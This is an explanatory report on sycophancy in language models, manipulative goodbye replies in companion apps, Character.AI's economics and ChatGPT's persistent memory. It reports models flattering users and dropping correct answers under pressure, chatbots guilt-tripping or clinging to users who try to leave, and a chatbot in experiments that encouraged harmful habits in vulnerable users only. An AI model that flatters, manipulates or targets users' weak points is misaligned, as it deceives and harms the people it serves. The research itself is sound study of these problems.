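Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the model's possible replies agree with it. If training finds the best model under the KL penalty described earlier, the new share is

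new share = pA / [pA + (1 − p)C]

A is the average of e^(score/β) over the agreeing replies, and C is the same average over the correcting replies. A smaller β means more optimization pressure. Agreement increases exactly when A is greater than C.

For example, if 20% of replies initially agree with the false belief and the reward model scores every agreeing reply one point higher than every correcting one, agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 and to 65% at β = 0.5. If correcting replies score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 8% at β = 1. When only 0.1% of replies initially agree, a one-point advantage for agreement raises that share to only about 0.3% at β = 1.

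Strong training can increase agreement even when agreeing replies score lower on average. Suppose correcting replies all score 1, while one in a hundred agreeing replies scores 8 and the rest score 0. Agreeing replies then average 0.08, and weak training (β = 10) reduces agreement from 20% to 19%. Stronger training (β = 1) favors the rare high-scoring replies enough to raise agreement to 74%.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A typical reward model therefore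 favoured correction more often than agreement, a milder result than the paper's title suggests.

The paper also makes the plausible but untested conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, since that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works this way, whereas paid raters usually judge conversations that someone else started.

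### Tracing sycophancy through open training pipelines

Most companies release only finished models, so outsiders can't see when sycophancy appeared. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three small models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The main stages were pre-training on ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, and preference training. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

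The researchers ran three tests on each copy. The first measured how often the copy abandoned a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user objected. The second measured agreement with the user's stated opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured social sycophancy in advice, such as emotional validation and acceptance of a doubtful premise. The table gives each score as a percentage.

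| Test | Model | Pre-training | SFT | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoned answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoned answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
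| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the stage that trains on checkable answers, which doesn't use anyone's approval.

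Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's internal activity when it gave agreeing and disagreeing answers, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction made the models' replies more sycophantic, though the effect was weak in OLMo 3. Examples from SFT and preference training scored similarly along this direction, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. This evidence is suggestive, since a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

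*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined two of the same pipelines and reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, then challenged the answers with 11 messages. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training, while Tülu 3's rate fell slightly.

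The difference seems to come from how OLMo 3's developers built their preference data. In about half of the pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the better reply and a tiny model (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the worse one. The large model was more capable but also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's replies counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

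Hardly any of the data showed a user challenging an answer, and the researchers found no example of a model wrongly giving in. The student model apparently learned to give in from small differences spread across many ordinary replies. Training it only to imitate the better replies produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, while six other comparison methods, including KTO, produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Counting sycophantic examples, as Yang and colleagues did, could therefore underestimate the effect of preference training, which uses the difference between two replies. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred replies were further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones in all three model families.

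Differences between the studies' tests may also explain part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues escalated their objections through four levels, ending with a citation, and OLMo 3 already gave in about 60% of the time after SFT. Blank and colleagues used a single challenge, which left more room to detect a later increase.

Neither result rules out the reward that OpenAI added to GPT-4o as a cause of sycophancy. Language models judged or wrote the preference data in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so these pipelines don't test what happens when users rate their own conversations. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of the SFT examples. Some of the sycophancy that appears in SFT may therefore originate in the preference training of another company's model.

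The evidence suggests that small assistants can become quite sycophantic without any user feedback, and that the effect of preference training depends heavily on the data. A model may still be sycophantic after its developer removes approval signals, and adding them may make the sycophancy worse, as happened in experiments with simulated users.

### What sycophantic replies do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On questions taken from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster 51% of the time. The Decoder quotes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors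 should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where other people had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

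| Rating | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to the first two ratings, and neither did telling participants that a person had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

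The experiments compared affirming replies with critical ones and had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people feel more at fault. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because participants often read them as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The study also measured intentions just after one conversation, and those intentions may not last.

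Sycophancy can also affect political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers concluded that people's preference for sycophantic chatbots and their failure to notice the sycophancy could create echo chambers that make views more extreme and people more overconfident. The work had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it.

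The most serious reports are much harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. We can't tell from either figure how many of these people would have become ill without ChatGPT. But a chatbot that validates delusions could plausibly make them worse, and even a small effect would matter in a group this large.

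### Whether people want it

People often say they would return to a sycophantic chatbot, but many prefer other kinds. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. More than half (54.6%) picked the sycophantic chatbot, well above the 33% expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that trained a chatbot on this choice would reward it for making users feel understood, even though nearly half of them would have preferred a different chatbot.

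These are stated preferences, and evidence of actual behavior is rarer. The employees' account of HH suggests that people did come back more often, but HH also differed from its rivals in other ways, and its flattery provoked a backlash within days. Perhaps a compliment feels good in a single conversation but becomes irritating once everyone notices the pattern.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas or pretending to be someone else. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out its affirmation and found it helpful. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue that removing sycophancy entirely would be a mistake. Their evidence supports keeping warmth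 and emotional support, which a chatbot can offer without endorsing a false belief or harmful plan.

### How current models compare

Many published scores are for models that companies have since replaced, and results from one test don't carry over to another. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. That comparison didn't directly measure agreement or flattery.

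Newer tests put models under more realistic pressure. *SPINE* (2026) measures sycophancy when a user keeps pushing over many turns. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers eleven commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and pairs each conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line. The control matters because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. If a model changed 12% of its answers after an objection and 9% after a neutral message, the objection would account for only three percentage points, but without the control all 12 would look like sycophancy.

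The eleven models received each request without stored history, so the test can't show how they respond to a user after months of conversation. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

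## Companion apps and the pursuit of retention

People usually open a general-purpose assistant with a task in mind and leave when it is done. A companion app offers its chatbot as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship, so a conversation has no obvious end. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz let people choose from many characters. Users can become strongly attached. According to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

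### How the apps earn money

Companion apps sell subscriptions, charge for extras and show ads. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Five sold premium features, and three of those five also carried ads. Character.AI earned most of its revenue in 2025 from a $9.99 monthly subscription for features such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

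What a subscriber is worth depends on how long they stay:

revenue per subscriber = monthly price / share of subscribers who cancel each month

If an app charges $10 a month and 20% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for five months and pays $50. Cutting the cancellation rate to 10% doubles that to $100. Ad revenue depends more directly on time spent in the app, since a longer session has room for more ads.

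All of these sources of income reward return visits, but not always long conversations, because the company pays for the computing behind every reply. A subscriber who pays every month and rarely talks is very profitable. An app that relies on ads gains from a longer chat only if the extra ads bring in more than the extra replies cost.

### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Unlike users of a video app, some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond before they go. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness companion Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from a study of loneliness. The share across all the conversations is 13%. De Freitas and colleagues later write that nearly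 a quarter of users of the three say goodbye, but this is true only of Cleverbot.

Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones. Part of this increase may be because the search covered the whole conversation, and a longer one has more chances to contain a matching word. None of the data came from Replika, Chai or Character.AI, so we don't know how often people say goodbye on those apps.

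### How six apps replied

The researchers then tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
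| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* gives 43%, which probably comes from an earlier version of the paper. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.

About a third of the manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the chatbot acted as if the user needed its permission to leave, and in 3% it ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

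Some of these replies might be innocent, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" after only four exchanges. Because the conversations were short, the audit also provides little evidence about how a companion responds to someone it has talked to for months. It could be more or less manipulative with them.

Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them. None of its 200 replies were manipulative, so its true rate of manipulation is probably below 2%. But unlike the other apps, Flourish focuses on mental health, operates as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium features at the time. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

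### Designed, learned or imitated

A developer could have written the tactics into a chatbot's instructions. Training on engagement data could also have favoured them, since a reward model like Chai's would give a high score to a plea that draws one more message. Or the language model could have learned them from fiction in which characters beg others to stay or physically stop them from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right, and their audit could not have done so because it recorded only replies, which could look the same in all three cases.

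One app's chatbot wrote that it grabbed the user by the arm, in the style of a stage direction common in online role-play, which hints that it was imitating such writing. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also talked to popular characters that the apps displayed. A possessive vampire character may be popular because many users want one. An app that promotes its most popular characters could then spread clingy goodbyes even if nobody trained the model on engagement.

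Chai has published the clearest evidence of training on engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. This is only weak evidence that such training was not the main cause, because the other companies' methods are largely unknown and the researchers accessed Chai's chatbots through a software interface that may not have used the same models as the app.

A company could settle the question for its own product by sending the same goodbye to the same character with and without the developer's instructions, and then to copies of the model from before and after engagement training. The answer would matter for the remedy, since deleting an instruction is much easier than changing the reward or retraining a model that learned from thousands of melodramatic love stories.

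### What holds people after a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then told them to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six scripted replies, five taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with a companion from a fictional company and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments, with intention to quit on a scale from 0 to 100.

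| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

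All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint was the most effective, and the paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to the hint's effect on the number of messages. The multiple is large partly because people sent almost no messages after the neutral reply. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds.

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and used the answers to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra activity. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra activity. These estimates rely on feelings people recalled afterwards, so they are weaker evidence than the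 effects on behaviour.

The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the participant was polite, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. These messages would appear as engagement in a session log even though the participant was trying to leave.

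A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both lengths of chat. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment almost unchanged, which supports the earlier result.

Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so few of them can have had an urgent reason to leave. People who did have one would probably be harder to keep in the conversation. The hint also gives people a sensible reason to stay, since anyone might ask a friend what the one more thing was. A friend usually does have something more to say, but Jessie's line was scripted, so the chatbot had to make up whatever came next.

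### The tactic that costs the company least

Three of the five tactics significantly raised people's intentions to quit the app and to criticize it: refusing to let the user go, claiming to need them, and demanding an answer. Complaining about an early exit raised neither intention, and neither did the hint, even though it kept people longest. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it warns companies that the tactics that extend use also make people more likely to quit and to criticize the app.

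A company that tested these replies for both engagement and cancellations would therefore reject the crudest ones and keep the hint that the chatbot has something more to say. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently they didn't mind enough to stop using the app. Bad publicity and cancellations may therefore protect users from replies in which the chatbot describes grabbing their arm, but not from the hint.

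These ratings come from people who read one exchange in an app they had never used. With repeated use, people might find the hint irritating or learn to ignore it. De Freitas (2026), in a later summary also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they think the app is trying to manipulate them. If so, telling users about the tactic could weaken it.

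### Loneliness and dependence

Time with a companion could still be good for people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists better emotional well-being, more autonomy and better relationships with other people among the possible benefits. The best-known evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), also by De Freitas and colleagues. Contrary Research, a venture investor's research arm, quotes the paper's finding that companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In one part of that work, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers attribute the relief largely to feeling heard.

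Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for 10 minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups showed no significant overall difference in social health or relationships. A trial of this size would probably miss effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so modest benefits or harms remain possible.

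*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less.

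The link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

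Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth more precisely in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, much as Yang and colleagues did with their sycophancy direction. In trials involving 3,532 people, moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A company that selected for attachment could therefore find a version that people grow fond of but don't benefit from.

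A conversation with a companion app can make someone feel less lonely that evening, but the longer trials give little reason to expect that regular use reduces loneliness over the long term. They also provide little evidence about the heaviest users, because participants in the trials by De Freitas, Guingrich and their colleagues talked for 10 to 15 minutes a day, while some commercial apps report averages of an hour or more.

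### Two hours a day on Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion two years later. In 2025, its chief executive said that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day with its characters, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, compared with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. By late 2026, the average was 120 minutes, according to a legal filing by US states described in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

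The number of users seems to have fallen over the same period. The Decoder gives 20 million a month in 2025, while the states' filing gives about 12 million, though L.A. Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) still reports over 20 million. If the number did fall, the average could have risen without anyone spending more time on the app. For example, if 12 million people used it for 120 minutes a day and 8 million used it for 20, the average would be 80 minutes. If the 8 million light users then left, the average would rise to 120, which would look like progress to anyone tracking only the average.

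More than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million-plus American accounts belonged to people who gave their age as under 18, according to Infobae, and other users may have lied about their age. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm, and it settled five cases in early 2026. The settlements did not determine whether the chatbots had caused the harm. In a separate case, Kentucky alleges that the company's design "prioritises engagement over child wellbeing" (The Straits Times, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*). The company says it prioritizes safety.

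In late 2025, Character.ai stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) lists among the company's new safety measures. The change cut off some of its most devoted users. Lawsuits over companion apps also prompted new laws in California governing them.

### A popular app that lost money

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to court papers.

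Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*, drawing on 404 Media's account of the documents, gives revenue of $5.3 million for August 2026, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads. If every subscriber paid the full $9.99, about 280,000 people were subscribing, or 2.3% of monthly users. Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, an average of $7 million a month. That is 58 cents per monthly user, compared with 44 cents of revenue.

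On top of its computing costs, the company spent $2.5 million a month on pay and benefits. Together these leave roughly $4 million of the monthly loss unexplained. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and court documents also say the company's technology was expensive to run.

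According to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026), the company had tried to close the gap by fine-tuning open models instead of building its own base models, cutting staff, introducing ads in mid-2025 and charging for extra features from early 2026. These changes reduced its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in 2024, but they also annoyed the users it needed to keep. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a user revolt over ads, usage limits and frustrating guardrails.

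Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform in December 2026 with a bid of just over $32 million. The sale still needed the court's approval. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a technology licence and some legal claims. The winning bid works out to less than $3 per monthly user, even though the average user reportedly spent two hours a day on the app.

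### Engagement that costs more than it earns

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, draws a broad conclusion from one company's failure, but Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't show that optimizing chatbots for engagement always fails. Chai has openly done this since 2023 and was apparently still growing. It claims in a press release to have annual recurring revenue of over $80 million, or about $6.7 million a month, more than Character.AI made in its best month, though the release doesn't mention profit (Chai AI, 2026).

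Engagement can be a poor proxy for the company's interests as well as the user's. If everyone on Character.AI had talked for 10% longer, and computing costs and ad revenue had risen in proportion, computing would have cost another $700,000 a month and ads would have brought in another $250,000. To make up the difference, the company would have needed about 45,000 more subscribers, an increase of 16%. A reply that kept people talking without persuading them to subscribe, or to stay subscribed, would have increased the company's losses.

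Because each reply costs money to generate, managers have a reason to prefer return visits and subscriptions to more time spent chatting, and Character.AI did eventually limit use. But this restraint depends on the price of computing. On the August figures, ads alone would cover the cost of extra time only if the cost of a conversation fell by about 64%. Character.AI had already halved its total computing bill in under two years, although some of that saving may have come from having fewer users.

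## Persistent memory as a reason to return

Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps and uses across separate conversations. It can bring people back, because someone who has told one assistant about their job, their children and their bad knee would have to explain it all again to another. A company that pays for every reply has good reason to prefer return visits over long conversations.

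Small changes in the return rate can have a large effect on how long people use a product. As with companion-app subscriptions, the average length of use in months is one divided by the share of users who leave each month. If 80% of users come back each month, the average user stays for 5 months. Raising that to 85% lengthens the average stay by a third, to 6.7 months. The effect is larger when the return rate is already high, so going from 90% to 95% doubles the stay from 10 months to 20. These figures assume a constant return rate, which is only a rough approximation because people often leave soon after signing up.

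### How memory works

Telling a chatbot something doesn't change the language model's weights. Memory is usually text that other software stores and later adds to the model's prompt, in four steps:

1. A model extracts something from a conversation, such as "The user is vegetarian."
2. The software stores this note with the user's account.
3. In a later conversation, the software retrieves notes that seem relevant.
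4. It inserts them in the prompt, often with an instruction to personalize the reply.

Retrieval can use embeddings, the same kind of lists of numbers that semantic IDs start from. Suppose the user asks what to cook tonight. The embedding of this question might have a similarity of 0.6 to the note about being vegetarian, 0.4 to one about training for a marathon and 0.1 to one about learning Python. If the software inserts the two closest notes, the model can suggest a vegetarian meal for a runner. The user may not see the notes behind the suggestion.

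Persistent memory can take several forms. A saved fact is a short note that the user can read and delete. Search over past chats uses the conversations themselves, so it can recover details that nobody noted down. A compiled profile is a summary that a model writes from many conversations and revises over time. It can connect things the user never mentioned together, such as a new baby and a series of questions about debt.

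ChatGPT's memory began with saved facts in April 2024. OpenAI says that version relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a July trip to Singapore, and that its notes went out of date. In April 2025, the company let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well, using a background process called "dreaming" to organize what it found. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026. ChatGPT now writes a summary that users can read and correct, and OpenAI planned to extend dreaming to free accounts for the first time, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

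### What ChatGPT keeps and what users can remove

In late 2026, ChatGPT could personalize replies with past chats, saved memories, a user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The available features depended on the user's plan and region.

| Form of memory | What it holds | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Separate notes, including some the user never asked for | Delete the note and the chat it came from |
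| Chat history | Information from past chats, with no separate storage limit | Delete the chats, or turn the feature off and allow up to 30 days |
| Memory summary | An overview of what ChatGPT may use | Delete it and turn memory off, though past chats remain |

The controls leave some gaps. A user can click "Don't mention this again" to make ChatGPT less likely to bring up their divorce, but this doesn't delete the source. To erase the subject, they have to check the summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, files and connected apps. The list of sources under a reply can help, although it may be incomplete. Turning memory off also leaves old chats in place, so ChatGPT can build new memories from them if the user turns it back on.

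OpenAI turns the newest form of memory off by default for healthcare customers and regulated workspaces. Its help page gives no default for personal accounts. The company also offers a yearly recap of a person's conversations, which is a small reward for leaving memory on. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the recap is available only to people who use ChatGPT enough and have both saved memories and chat history turned on.

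Anthropic's Claude also has memory, and some rivals can draw on much more than conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app can use their Facebook and Instagram activity. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini may therefore not have to start from nothing. They could lose more by leaving Google, because few other companies have a record of their searches.

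### Better answers, switching costs and leverage

Memory can raise retention by improving the answers. If ChatGPT has a record of which camera someone owns, it can recommend a lens that fits. This serves the user as long as the memory is accurate and the user doesn't mind the company having it.

Memory can also discourage people from switching assistants, because they lose its benefits when they start again elsewhere. Suppose a user gets 10 points of value a month from an assistant that has already stored information about them. A rival with a better model would be worth 12 points a month once it had stored as much, but only 8 in each of the first three months.

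| Choice | First three months | Next nine months | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Switch and start again | 24 | 108 | 132 |
| Switch and bring the memory | 36 | 108 | 144 |

Switching is the better choice over a year, but a user who tries the rival for a week will find it worse because it lacks the first company's notes about them. The first company can therefore keep this user with an inferior product and has less reason to improve it. Deleting the notes would remove this barrier to switching but would also make the first company's answers worse. Letting the user take the notes to the rival would remove the barrier without that loss.

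Most worryingly, memory could give the system a more precise model of what influences a particular user. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of users whose profiles marked them as vulnerable, while behaving well with everyone else. The researchers wrote those profiles themselves, but an assistant with memory could have a real profile of each user before the conversation starts.

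Memory also reduces the shortage of data about any one person. By the rule of thumb given earlier, comparing two styles of reply takes about 1,600 reactions to each if the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation. At ten replies a day, a single user would provide all 3,200 reactions in about eleven months, and larger differences would show up much sooner. The company would have to vary the style systematically and record the results, and the user's tastes could change in the meantime.

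A higher return rate could come from any combination of these effects. A company could measure the total effect by randomly giving memory to some users and not others. To isolate the switching cost, it could offer some users with memory an easy way to move it to a competitor and see how many more of them leave. It could also compare memory limited to practical facts with memory that includes fears and moods, to get some idea of how much it gains from knowing a user's weak points.

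### What ChatGPT saved about its users

News reports in November 2026, such as Dir.bg's *ChatGPT изгражда подробни психологически профили на потребителите си*, warned that ChatGPT was building detailed psychological profiles of its users. The reports drew on *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026). The researchers recruited 80 regular users who had obtained their ChatGPT archives under European data protection law and agreed to donate them. The archives of 65 of them together contained 2,050 saved memories.

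In 96% of cases, Dash and colleagues found no request to save anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently, but probably not enough to change the result much. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save useful details without a request.

About 52% of the memories described the user's state of mind, which is the basis for the talk of psychological profiles. Most of these were fairly ordinary, with about 73% recording a preference, wish or goal. Only 14% of them, or about 7% of all the memories, recorded an emotion. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* rightly points out that the study didn't find a hidden, continuously updated psychological assessment of every user.

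One ChatGPT memory entry recorded that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Another recorded that someone relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to their doctors. Williams and colleagues had described some of their vulnerable users as too dependent on the chatbot, and this second entry described a real person in much the same way. Nothing in the study that reported these entries suggests that OpenAI has used such entries to keep people talking.

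Dash and colleagues also found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the memories. About 7% of the memories contained data from specially protected categories, and 35% of participants had health information saved. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's policy against saving sensitive information unless the user asks. The labels are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o assigned them, and on a sample they matched the researchers' labels only 74% of the time.

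The memories were mostly accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% as restating or summarizing something the user had written and 14% as reasonable inferences, which leaves 9% with little or no support. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. News reports often say that 84% of memories came directly from users, but that figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, which is a weaker test of accuracy.

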